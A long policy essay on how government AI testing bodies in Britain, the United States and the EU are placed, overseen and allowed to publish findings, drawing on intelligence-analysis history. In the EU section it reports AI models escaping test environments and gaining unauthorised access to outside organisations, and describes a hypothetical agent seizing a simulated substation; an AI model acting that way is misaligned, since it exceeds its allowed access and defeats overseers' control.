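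Narrow testing can also mislead the public. Reich and his colleagues worried that people would treat their tests as a certificate of safety, although the tests covered only a few dangers and had no bearing on ordinary uses of AI. Companies benefit from this confusion because they can say the government has checked their models. Testers could reduce it with little effort by listing in every report the risks they did not examine.

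On balance, a narrow mandate is reasonable for a small body if someone else studies the risks it leaves out. Britain partly met this condition in 2025. Lutnick's statement names other agencies that would help CAISI with the topics in its mandate, but none that would study risks too uncertain to count as demonstrable.

### Bills to put the bodies in statute

The American bill that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, but it still had to pass both chambers. It would establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*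 (2026).

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the centre to measure the risks of AI systems, including risks to national and economic security, and to assess both American systems and those of foreign adversaries. The centre would also set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with companies, look for ways to prevent attacks such as jailbreaks and tampering, and support voluntary standards. It would have to support activities that keep the United States in the lead as well, so the bill preserves some of the tension in Lutnick's mandate. The bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement powers.

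The bill gives the director some freedom to choose what the centre assesses. She could assess "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and take any other action she considered necessary for the centre's general activities. She would also lead in defining which systems the centre covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and others.

Transformer argues that a statute would protect the centre from political influence and from an administration that wanted to abolish it. A statute would make abolition harder, but the commerce secretary would appoint the director and could choose someone with no interest in difficult questions. Congress would still have to fund the centre each year. The section creating the centre would also expire five years after enactment, so its mandate would end unless Congress renewed it.

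Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a much larger bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would put existing programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Transformer reports that the override left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats found it too broad. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties were negotiating a separate AI safety bill in September.

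In July 2025, a British MP asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. She mentioned no plan to give the institute such powers.

### Letting a body choose some of its own questions

A statute can also limit the body to a narrow list of risks for years. One remedy would be to let the body choose some of its own questions, for example by reserving a tenth of its budget for them. At the House bill's funding level, that would be $2 million a year.

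In a difficult hypothetical case, a security institute builds a simulated accounts department to test whether AI agents could commit fraud inside a company. It also has the agents do the department's ordinary work, and they complete 90% of it for a small fraction of a clerk's pay. Four employers who helped design the test mention that they have stopped hiring clerks. The government has just promised that AI will create jobs, and the institute's mandate does not cover employment.

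Under Kyle's letter or Lutnick's statement, the institute would have no duty to report any of this. The House bill is less clear because it does not define "economic security risk", and a director might argue that mass unemployment is one. Critics could reply that Obernolte and Trahan's larger draft has separate provisions for monitoring AI's effects on workers, which suggests that its sponsors did not see such monitoring as the centre's job.

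If the director could choose some questions herself, she could follow up the result, but there are good reasons to limit how far she goes. The test shows that agents can do the tasks, but not how many clerks will lose their jobs, which also depends on wages, demand and what other work the clerks could do. Four employers are also not a representative sample. The institute's staff may know little about labour markets, and if they already fear AI, they may keep choosing questions likely to produce alarming answers. Companies that opened their models for security tests might refuse next time if the results appeared in a forecast of layoffs.

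The rule therefore works for the test result but not for the forecast. The institute should be free to report anything it learns during authorized work, including that the agents completed 90% of the tasks. It could spend its reserved money on similar tests of other office jobs, which it knows how to run. It should pass the question of job losses to a body with economists, such as the national statistics office, and publish the referral. The minister could still refuse to pay for a larger study, but she would have to do so in public.

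## Placement within government and distance from political leaders

A director who can choose some of her own questions still needs someone in power to read the answers. Political leaders may never hear the findings of an institute several layers below them, but if it works close to them, they will hear early enough to ask for changes. Americans argued about this choice when they were setting up the CIA, and it came up again in 2026, when the British and American governments both moved their AI testers closer to political leaders.

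### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent was a Yale historian who ran research teams for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. After the war his researchers went to the State Department, which divided them among its regional policy offices, and Kent resigned. He then wrote *Strategic Intelligence* (1949). In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Davis calls it probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis.

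Kent believed that leaders need knowledge of the outside world that doesn't depend on their hopes, and that analysts who work directly for policymakers pick up the office's "line". He thought good management could stop a boss from wasting analysts' time on errands and trivial questions, but nothing could stop the analysts from slanting their work to suit the boss's wishes and fears. Yet he didn't want them isolated, writing that intelligence is useless if leaders ignore it. He conceded that being too far from policy was more dangerous than being too close. His compromise was a separate organisation whose analysts would keep asking policymakers what they needed to know.

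Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, reviewed the book the same year and disagreed with most of it. He complained that intelligence officials treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which they only had to read out. He thought leaders could change events and analysts should show them where. *The Function of Intelligence* (Kendall, 1949) contrasts a forecast that General de Gaulle will come to power in six months with a list of the factors that will decide whether he does, and how outsiders could influence them. Analysts can write such a list only if they know what their leaders want and can do, which requires some knowledge of domestic politics. Kendall also doubted that leaders would give guidance to analysts who offered them so little in return.

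An AI institute that followed Kent's approach might report that a new model can find serious flaws in banking software. Kendall would want the institute to add which banks could repair their systems before the model's release and what a three-week delay would achieve. A minister would find the fuller report more useful, but the tester who writes it has to consider delay as a policy option, and she will soon learn whether the minister has already ruled it out.

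Settling the argument would require knowing how much more often leaders use assessments from people close to them, and how much more often those people slant their findings. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 models are dangerous. A distant institute warns about 90 and wrongly clears 10, but the minister relies on only a fifth of its reports, so she acts on 18 warnings and trusts 2 false assurances. An institute in her own office, under pressure, warns about only 50 and wrongly clears the other 50, but she relies on 70% of its reports, so she acts on 35 warnings and trusts 35 false assurances. Those false assurances matter because a minister who trusts one probably won't be cautious, whereas she might be if she had heard nothing. This trade-off helps explain how Kent could think distance the greater danger and still insist on a separate organisation.

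Davis, who spent years as a CIA analyst, offers some evidence for both men in his account of the agency's next four decades. In the 1950s President Eisenhower held regular meetings on national security, and the briefing books for them drew on the agencies' estimates, so policymakers had a reason to read the estimates. Kennedy worked less formally, and the analysts' work often came too late. In the early 1960s the CIA also moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia. By the 1970s Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were bypassing its analysts, many of whom assumed good work would find readers without their help. In the 1980s Robert Gates pushed analysts back towards policymakers and wanted every assessment to spell out what it meant for American policy. Analysts in a course Davis taught cited Kent to justify resisting Gates. At least one senior official later praised the work that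 followed as more useful.

Analysts who worked far from political leaders lost readers, and some of those whom Gates brought closer accused him of slanting their drafts. But the presidents also changed, so nobody can fully separate the effect of distance from that of a president's dislike of the CIA. Eisenhower's example suggests that a regular place in the decision process may matter more than a nearby office. Placement also doesn't explain everything, because during the Vietnam War the Johnson administration went from ignoring the CIA to pressing it between 1964 and 1967, although the agency hadn't moved.

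Following one body through a move within government would provide better evidence. Researchers could keep its drafts, record who read them and check whether its conclusions shifted towards what leaders had said in public. AI institutes suit such a study unusually well because outsiders can rerun some of the tests on released models and see whether the official findings have become milder.

### CAISSI and the White House

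CAISSI is still formally part of the Commerce Department. But around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it with him, according to a report by The Information that Reuters summarised on 12 October. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to them. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

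In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current employees, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president would make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

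The supporters have a good argument about prominence. The centre played little part when the administration restricted Anthropic's models earlier in the year, and test results can't protect anyone if they arrive after the decision. Their argument about money is more doubtful. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress has to grant it, and Davis points out that an intelligence unit needs some independence from the administration to keep Congress's trust. Members of Congress were already asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

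Critics worry that the White House could change CAISI's findings, though they haven't identified one that it did change. The informality of the arrangement makes such changes harder to detect. When the reporting line is formal, an investigator knows whose requests to look for, and a director can refuse requests from anyone else. The public knows about the pressure over the Tren de Aragua memo because Gabbard's chief of staff put his demands in emails. A spoken request would leave no such record. CAISI also lacks a permanent director who might object to such a request, and the head of NIST is filling in.

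Rivalry inside the administration is another danger. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described a worsening clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. If CAISSI's leaders work for Cairncross, Bessent has a reason to treat an unwelcome test result as his rival's opinion. According to Davis, one advantage of a separate intelligence unit is that all the officials competing for a president's attention can use it.

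Davis also describes a milder kind of closeness, in which intelligence agencies lend analysts to policy offices for a year or two to do the office's work and learn what it needs. Agencies have long done this, and he would allow much shorter loans too, as long as nobody presents the analyst's policy work as an intelligence assessment. Lending three CAISI experts to the White House would give it the technical help it wants. The reported plan goes further because it concerns the centre's leadership, which presumably includes people who approve its findings.

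### AISI beside the AI Taskforce

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. Within the Cabinet Office, it joins the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains a new AI Taskforce.

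The taskforce is meant to transform public services and "unlock growth". Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers explained that the taskforce is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid pandemic, an empowered unit that answered clearly to the prime minister. They also wanted to spread AI through the civil service urgently and to have AI represented in Cabinet.

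These are reasons for a taskforce, but it is less obvious why the testers had to move as well. According to the fact sheet, responsibility for AISI is moving "to deliver this step change", meaning the adoption of AI across the civil service. That may just be loose drafting. Ministers didn't tell AISI to soften its findings in either announcement, but they also didn't explain how they would keep its work separate from the taskforce's.

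Separation matters because people responsible for spreading a technology have a reason to want good test results. Suppose the taskforce has promised, in the prime minister's name, to put an AI assistant in every benefits office by spring, and AISI discovers that claimants can trick it into revealing other people's records. The finding threatens that promise, and it goes to the minister who has to keep it. Even if the minister doesn't order anyone to change the finding, testers who know the launch date and have met the team behind it may call the flaw "fixable" when they would otherwise have called it "serious".

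This conflict existed before July, however. The abolished department also promoted AI, so AISI has never been part of a neutral body. The move could even help, since a taskforce that buys AI systems needs to know which ones fail, and testers nearby can warn it before it signs a contract. AISI can evidently reach Burnham, whose office released a November warning from AISI's directors within a day. But the warning helped him, because he was calling for global action on AI at the time. A finding that delayed one of the taskforce's projects would test AISI's independence much better.

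In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop doubts that centralisation will even speed up adoption. She notes that the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise the state when it was in the Cabinet Office. The AI minister now divides his time between two departments, and the digital service belongs to a third. She considers the whole reorganisation a mistake, but her objections concern focus and coordination, and these could be valid even if ministers read AISI's findings more attentively than before.

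On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, that the institute had been slow to arrange a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. AISI then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

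Byrne doesn't blame the move, and the request was almost two months old, so it probably reached AISI before the reorganisation. Summer holidays and the upheaval may explain the delay. The delay still matters because MPs are an important alternative audience for findings that ministers would rather ignore. By convention, British civil servants appearing before a committee speak for their ministers, and AISI's staff now work in the prime minister's own office.

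### The Butler review and the Joint Intelligence Committee

Britain has kept its senior intelligence assessors at the centre of government for decades. The Joint Intelligence Committee, based in the Cabinet Office, brings together agency heads and senior officials to agree on assessments for ministers. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons with the committee's authority. The committee had warned that the intelligence was limited, but the dossier didn't make this clear enough, and the public trusted the claims more than the intelligence justified.

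Two inquiries examined how this happened. According to a British Academy article, Lord Hutton, a judge who investigated the death of a weapons expert, thought the committee's chair, John Scarlett, might have been "subconsciously influenced" by the prime minister's press staff, who had suggested wording changes. Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence itself and reported in July 2004. He found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to an Acronym Institute summary.

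Butler nevertheless saw a strong case for choosing a chair who had dealt with ministers in a very senior role and was "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post". The UK government confirmed in its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) that it had accepted this recommendation. The Independent reported that Blair had promoted Scarlett to head MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and that Butler thought he should still take the job. The recommendation therefore wasn't an accusation that Scarlett had traded his judgment for promotion. An official who hopes for another post from the prime minister has a reason to please him, and outsiders can't tell whether the official acted on it. Choosing someone at the end of a career removes most of that reason. It does much less to prevent the influence Hutton described, since a chair with no ambitions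 left can still absorb the views of people he talks to every day.

The government kept the committee at the centre. It enlarged the staff who draft the assessments by about a third, set up a team to challenge their work, and gave the drafters access to a confidential counsellor for complaints. It also promised to keep its own case separate from the committee's assessment in future publications. These arrangements are close to Kent's compromise, in which assessors work near the leaders but have some protection from them.

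Ministers could give AISI most of the same protections without moving it again. The rule about a last post would need adapting, because a director who expects nothing more from government may still hope for a job at an AI company. AISI's problem with its neighbours is also more lasting, because the taskforce will want AI to spread for as long as the taskforce exists, whereas Blair's staff in 2002 wanted help with one argument for a few months.

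### The president's science advisers

The White House has ordered an assessment of AI risk from people much closer to the president than CAISI's testers. In October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, also became Trump's "AI czar", assigned to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead. He therefore oversees the agencies that warn about AI and is also responsible for American progress in it.

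At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last could include risks that Lutnick's list of demonstrable dangers omits. The task force has 120 days to finish its work, until about mid-February 2027.

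The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the council's first thirteen members. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, whose companies build frontier models. Jensen Huang's Nvidia and Lisa Su's AMD sell the chips that run such models, and Larry Ellison's Oracle and Michael Dell's Dell Technologies also sell computing. Marc Andreessen invests in technology companies. When the White House announced the list in March, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) counted one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, and called the membership a striking departure from earlier councils. *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026) reports that two thirds of President Biden's thirty advisers belonged to the national academies of science, engineering and medicine.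 The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments.

These members know the industry, and the president who chose them will probably listen, which is what Kendall wanted from advisers. But many of them would lose money if the government slowed AI down. Some could instead gain from alarm about a rival's model, since Google and Meta compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The order that created the council, quoted by Fortune (2026), also gives the aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". As with Team B, readers can allow for the reviewers' outlook if they know how the president picked them.

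The possible biases of the council's co-chairs are harder to correct for. One co-chair, David Sacks, helped design the administration's AI policy before he left the White House for the council, and would be judging the dangers of a technology he had worked to promote. The other is Kratsios, to whom the CAISSI officials were to report. If the council concludes in February that a risk is small, CAISSI tests that appear to agree will be weak confirmation, because Kratsios will have supervised both the council and the tests.

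## The EU AI Office and the AI Act's scientific panel

The European Union's AI assessors have worked inside a political executive from the start. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade deals. A finding by its AI Office can lead to a fine, and it can also complicate a tariff negotiation that other Commission officials are conducting.

### An office inside the Commission

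The Commission created the Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, about a week before the member states approved the AI Act. *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) describes it as part of a wider effort to foster AI in Europe while protecting the public. Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established* lists both enforcement and promoting trustworthy AI among the Office's tasks. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Its head reports to the department's director-general, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She is one of 27 commissioners, led by Ursula von der Leyen, who share responsibility for the Commission's decisions.

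The AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate legal body, and any reference in the Act to the Office means the Commission. The commissioners could therefore reorganise the Office without a vote in Parliament, although someone in the Commission would still have to do the work the Act requires. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, which gives the Office some protection from member states, but no similar rule protects the Office's scientists from the commissioners.

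The commissioners don't always want a reassuring answer. In September 2026 von der Leyen publicly called for slowing the pace of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), and a finding that the models were harmless would have undercut her. On 9 October Virkkunen called the EU's existing rules adequate for rogue AI agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026), and a finding that the rules had a serious gap would have embarrassed her. Scientists in the Office may therefore feel pressure to overstate some dangers and understate others.

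### Powers over general-purpose models

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes four powers that the Commission has had over the providers of these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. It can evaluate a model, or have someone else do so, and require the provider to give access. It can order a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

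A company also risks a fine if it refuses access or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer. AISI has no comparable power. But the Commission usually begins with a structured dialogue rather than an order. The company can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

So far the Commission has used only the first power. In late August the Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, most of which weren't already in informal contact with it. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October. That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,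 2026).

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information. The Commission has therefore not yet tested its strongest powers against a company that resists them.

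These cases may also fall partly outside the Office's mandate. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt the Act covers them. People familiar with the cases told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Office can investigate a model's behaviour once it is on the market but may have no way to punish a company for an escape before release.

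The Office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, about one for each provider that received a request in August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the Office working on AI safety. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help spot models that might evade human oversight. But METR depends on the companies' goodwill.

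### Pressure during the Digital Omnibus

Industry tried to delay the rules before the Office could enforce them. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in major parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that included pausing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Days later Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told EU ministers in Brussels that they should relax their digital rules if they wanted lower steel and aluminium tariffs.

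Lutnick made his demand after the Commission had published its proposal, so the demand can't have caused it, though Washington had been complaining about EU technology rules for months. The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which was true. Changing a law is also a policy decision and doesn't politicize an assessment. But the Office's staff had seen their superiors rule out a pause in July and propose one four months later, and they may remember this when a company next asks for more time.

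The final law postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, but Cornelißen points out that it left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. The companies had wanted a pause there too. The Omnibus also made the Office the main supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions in fields such as policing and finance, where national authorities keep control. This gives an office that answers to the Commission more of the oversight of the largest developers.

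American pressure continued after the Omnibus. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen pledged to keep seeking international safety rules despite American resistance, while Trump dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". The Office still sent its October requests to two American companies. But a request for information does little harm to American interests, and a recall or a fine of several hundred million euros would be a harder test of the Office's independence.

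Pressure also comes from people who want stricter enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers, urging EU leaders to use every available power, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations. The Office needs that ability even if it never fines anyone, because a company's own account isn't enough to correct an overstated or understated risk.

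### Who chooses the experts

The scientific panel is meant to give the Office independent advice, including advice it hasn't asked for. The European Commission wrote most of the panel's detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission selects the experts after a public call for applications and may appoint up to 60. At least four fifths must come from EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

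The call opened in June 2025, and the Commission announced all 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The list in the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* includes eleven people from elsewhere, among them Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. The Commission appoints the panel's chair and vice-chair after the members recommend them by majority vote. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës for these posts.

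During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests, which also covers close relatives. The contract rule applies to experts' own contracts and doesn't mention their employers' contracts. This matters for Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member who co-founded Apollo Research, because Apollo signed its testing agreement with OpenAI in November. Nothing suggests the agreement has influenced him, but if the panel votes on an OpenAI model, the public should be able to find out whether he took part.

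Experts serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. It can dismiss those who no longer meet the conditions on independence or who break confidentiality, but an unwelcome opinion isn't a ground for dismissal. It has more discretion over renewal, because the regulation doesn't specify when it must renew a term. The Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure.

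### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a university engineer on the panel tests an AI agent sold across Europe, and in seven of twenty trials it takes control of a simulated electricity substation. She wants the panel to send the Office a qualified alert.

The Act allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, which include a presumption based on the computing power used to train it. The engineer relies on the first ground, citing the risk to the electricity supply. She may start work without permission, but the Commission pays experts only for tasks the Office has requested, so she works on the alert in her own time.

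An engineer on the panel who starts an inquiry on her own initiative could immediately lack the evidence she needs. For example, the company may have run the same test on a version with stronger safeguards, and she would like to see the results. The panel can ask the Commission to demand such records if a third of its 60 members agree. But the request has to come from a rapporteur, an expert whom officials have appointed to lead a task, and she may not be one. The Office can refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate, though it must give its reasons.

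Next she needs the votes of at least 31 of the 60 members. The regulation requires a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against her. Colleagues could reasonably doubt a result based on seven successes in a simulation, and some may prefer to wait for the company's data. The panel could make voting easier with a silence procedure, which counts members who don't object as agreeing.

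Once the panel has sent the alert through a secure channel, the Office has two weeks to handle it. But the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the engineer supplies that information. Suppose the Office asks the engineer how the agent behaves with the company's latest safeguards. Only the company knows, and the Office has the power to ask the company directly. An official who wanted to avoid the issue could keep the alert incomplete for months without rejecting it.

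When the alert is complete, the Office must either use one of its powers or close the alert, but it has no duty to act on the risk. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It must explain to the panel why it refuses a request for company records, and it must report regularly to the Board on such requests. The regulation contains no similar duty for closed alerts, so the Office could close the engineer's alert without giving reasons or telling the member states.

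If the Office acts instead, it appoints a rapporteur and two other experts from the panel to advise on the measures. It might ask the company for its test results, then evaluate the agent and discuss safeguards with the company before ordering anything. Each step is reasonable, but the company may have replaced the model before the Office completes them all.

The public might not learn of any of this. The regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests", but it doesn't list alerts. A lawyer could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, since the Act includes alerting the Office among the panel's tasks, but the secretariat would decide first. The engineer can't disclose confidential information she received through the panel, though she could probably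 publish her own trials, which she ran on a product anyone can buy. Three members can also ask the chair to seek a hearing with outside witnesses, and the hearing's conclusions must be public.

### The panel's first months

The Commission hasn't announced any qualified alerts, but it doesn't have to, so this is weak evidence that there have been none. On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss models escaping human control, whether people can still monitor models reliably, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

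On 23 November the members met in person for the first time. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their mandate is wider than the list Lutnick gave the American centre because it includes manipulation. The Office also invited the members to suggest topics for future work. They have had real influence on at least one investigation, but through questions the Office was willing to ask. An alert about a model the Office did not want to investigate would be much stronger evidence of their independence.

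### Food safety after BSE

The EU has separated scientific assessment from political decisions before. In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, and a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 1997 that the Commission had put the beef market ahead of human health, and criticised British influence over the Commission's scientific advice. The Commission first moved its scientific committees to its consumer policy department. A 2002 law then created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks while the Commission and the member states decide how to respond.

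EFSA has protections that the AI panel lacks. It is a separate legal body with its own scientific staff and budget, and a management board appoints its executive director, although from a list proposed by the Commission. It can begin an assessment on its own initiative. It must publish its scientific opinions, including minority views. The Commission can still reject its advice for economic or social reasons, but usually has to do so after the advice is public.

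EFSA's separation from the Commission helped with political pressure but didn't protect it from suspicion of industry influence. The chair of its management board, Diána Bánáti, left in 2012 to work for the International Life Sciences Institute, which food companies fund. In 2015 EFSA concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic. Critics attacked EFSA for relying on unpublished company studies. The two bodies had examined partly different evidence and asked different questions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that companies influenced EFSA. The EU still had to deal with EFSA's dependence on company evidence separately, and in 2019 it passed a law that opened such studies to the public.

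### Arguments for a separate agency

The best reason to move AI assessment out of the Commission is that Commission staff currently assess risks for the same people who promote AI and negotiate with Washington. Enforcement creates another conflict, because once commissioners have publicly blamed a company, a scientist who finds that its model is safe weakens their case. A separate assessor would have less at stake in either outcome, and companies might trust its findings more.

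Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that it is faster, because the Office can act on its own finding without waiting for another body's report. A new agency would also take years to set up. EFSA's founding law came almost six years after the BSE announcement, and frontier models change within months. But a body without enforcement powers can assess a model quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports Farrell's point that AISI published cyber tests of Anthropic's Mythos model within six days. Farrell still thinks voluntary access is too weak a basis and recommends combining British-style expertise with the EU's legal powers and a stronger scientific panel.

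The shortage of experts is a better argument against a new agency. If about forty people do the Office's safety work, splitting them between an assessor and an enforcer could leave both with too few experts to challenge a company. The enforcer would still need people who understand the tests, or it would have to accept the assessor's conclusions on trust.

Defenders of the Office also argue that companies give it access to their models because it can fine them. The record of ENISA, the EU's separate cybersecurity agency, is mixed evidence for this. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission's powers took effect, and by 10 September ENISA was testing newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic may have cooperated partly because it knew the powers were coming. EFSA gets safety studies in a different way, because companies must submit them to win approval to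 sell products such as pesticides. An EU law could likewise require AI companies to give a separate assessor access to their models, and leave the Commission to fine those that refuse.

A separate agency therefore makes sense once the EU has enough specialists to staff one. Until then, the Commission could fix the weakest parts of the alert procedure by amending its own regulation. It could limit how long the Office may hold back an alert as incomplete, require the Office to give written reasons for closing one, and pay experts who prepare alerts on their own initiative. It could also move the panel's secretariat out of the Office, so that officials who might prefer not to receive the panel's alerts no longer manage it.

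## Who decides whether a finding is published

The EU's rules leave it unclear whether the public would hear of a qualified alert. Britain and the United States have similar gaps in their publication rules. A minister who controls publication can withhold a troublesome report without changing a word of it, and the scientists who wrote it can still truthfully tell a committee that nobody interfered with their work.

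### Four publication rules

Suppose a government institute finds that a new model can shut down the pumps of a typical water company. The model's developer is about to open a data centre, and a minister has promised to attend the ceremony.

Under a fixed timetable, the institute must publish on a date set in advance, such as thirty days after the model's release. The minister can't stop the report without openly breaking the rule, but she can still press for milder wording or for leaving out the pumps. American intelligence agencies publish their threat assessment every year, and the 2026 edition appeared on schedule with very little in it about AI's dangers. A timetable still protects the institute's director from blame for publishing in the week of the ceremony, since she didn't choose the date.

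If the institute decides for itself whether to publish, its director can release a finding the same day, but she can also withhold it. She has reasons to do so. The minister influences her budget, the developer may refuse access next time, and both will hold her responsible for the timing because she chose it. A brave director will publish anyway, but outsiders may not find out for years whether the director is withholding findings.

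If a superior has to clear the report, the minister can hold it back without rejecting it, by asking for another review and letting it wait until after the ceremony. Welcome findings can go through in a day. Joe Kent ordered the release of the Tren de Aragua memo after reading a version he liked. Clearance also has a proper use, because someone outside the testing team may notice that a draft reveals a trade secret or a method of attack.

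If the rule is not to publish, only officials receive the finding. The testers may write more frankly, and the minister may act on what they tell her, but the water companies can't prepare and nobody outside government can check the work. If the finding leaks, the leaker chooses which parts to reveal to the public.

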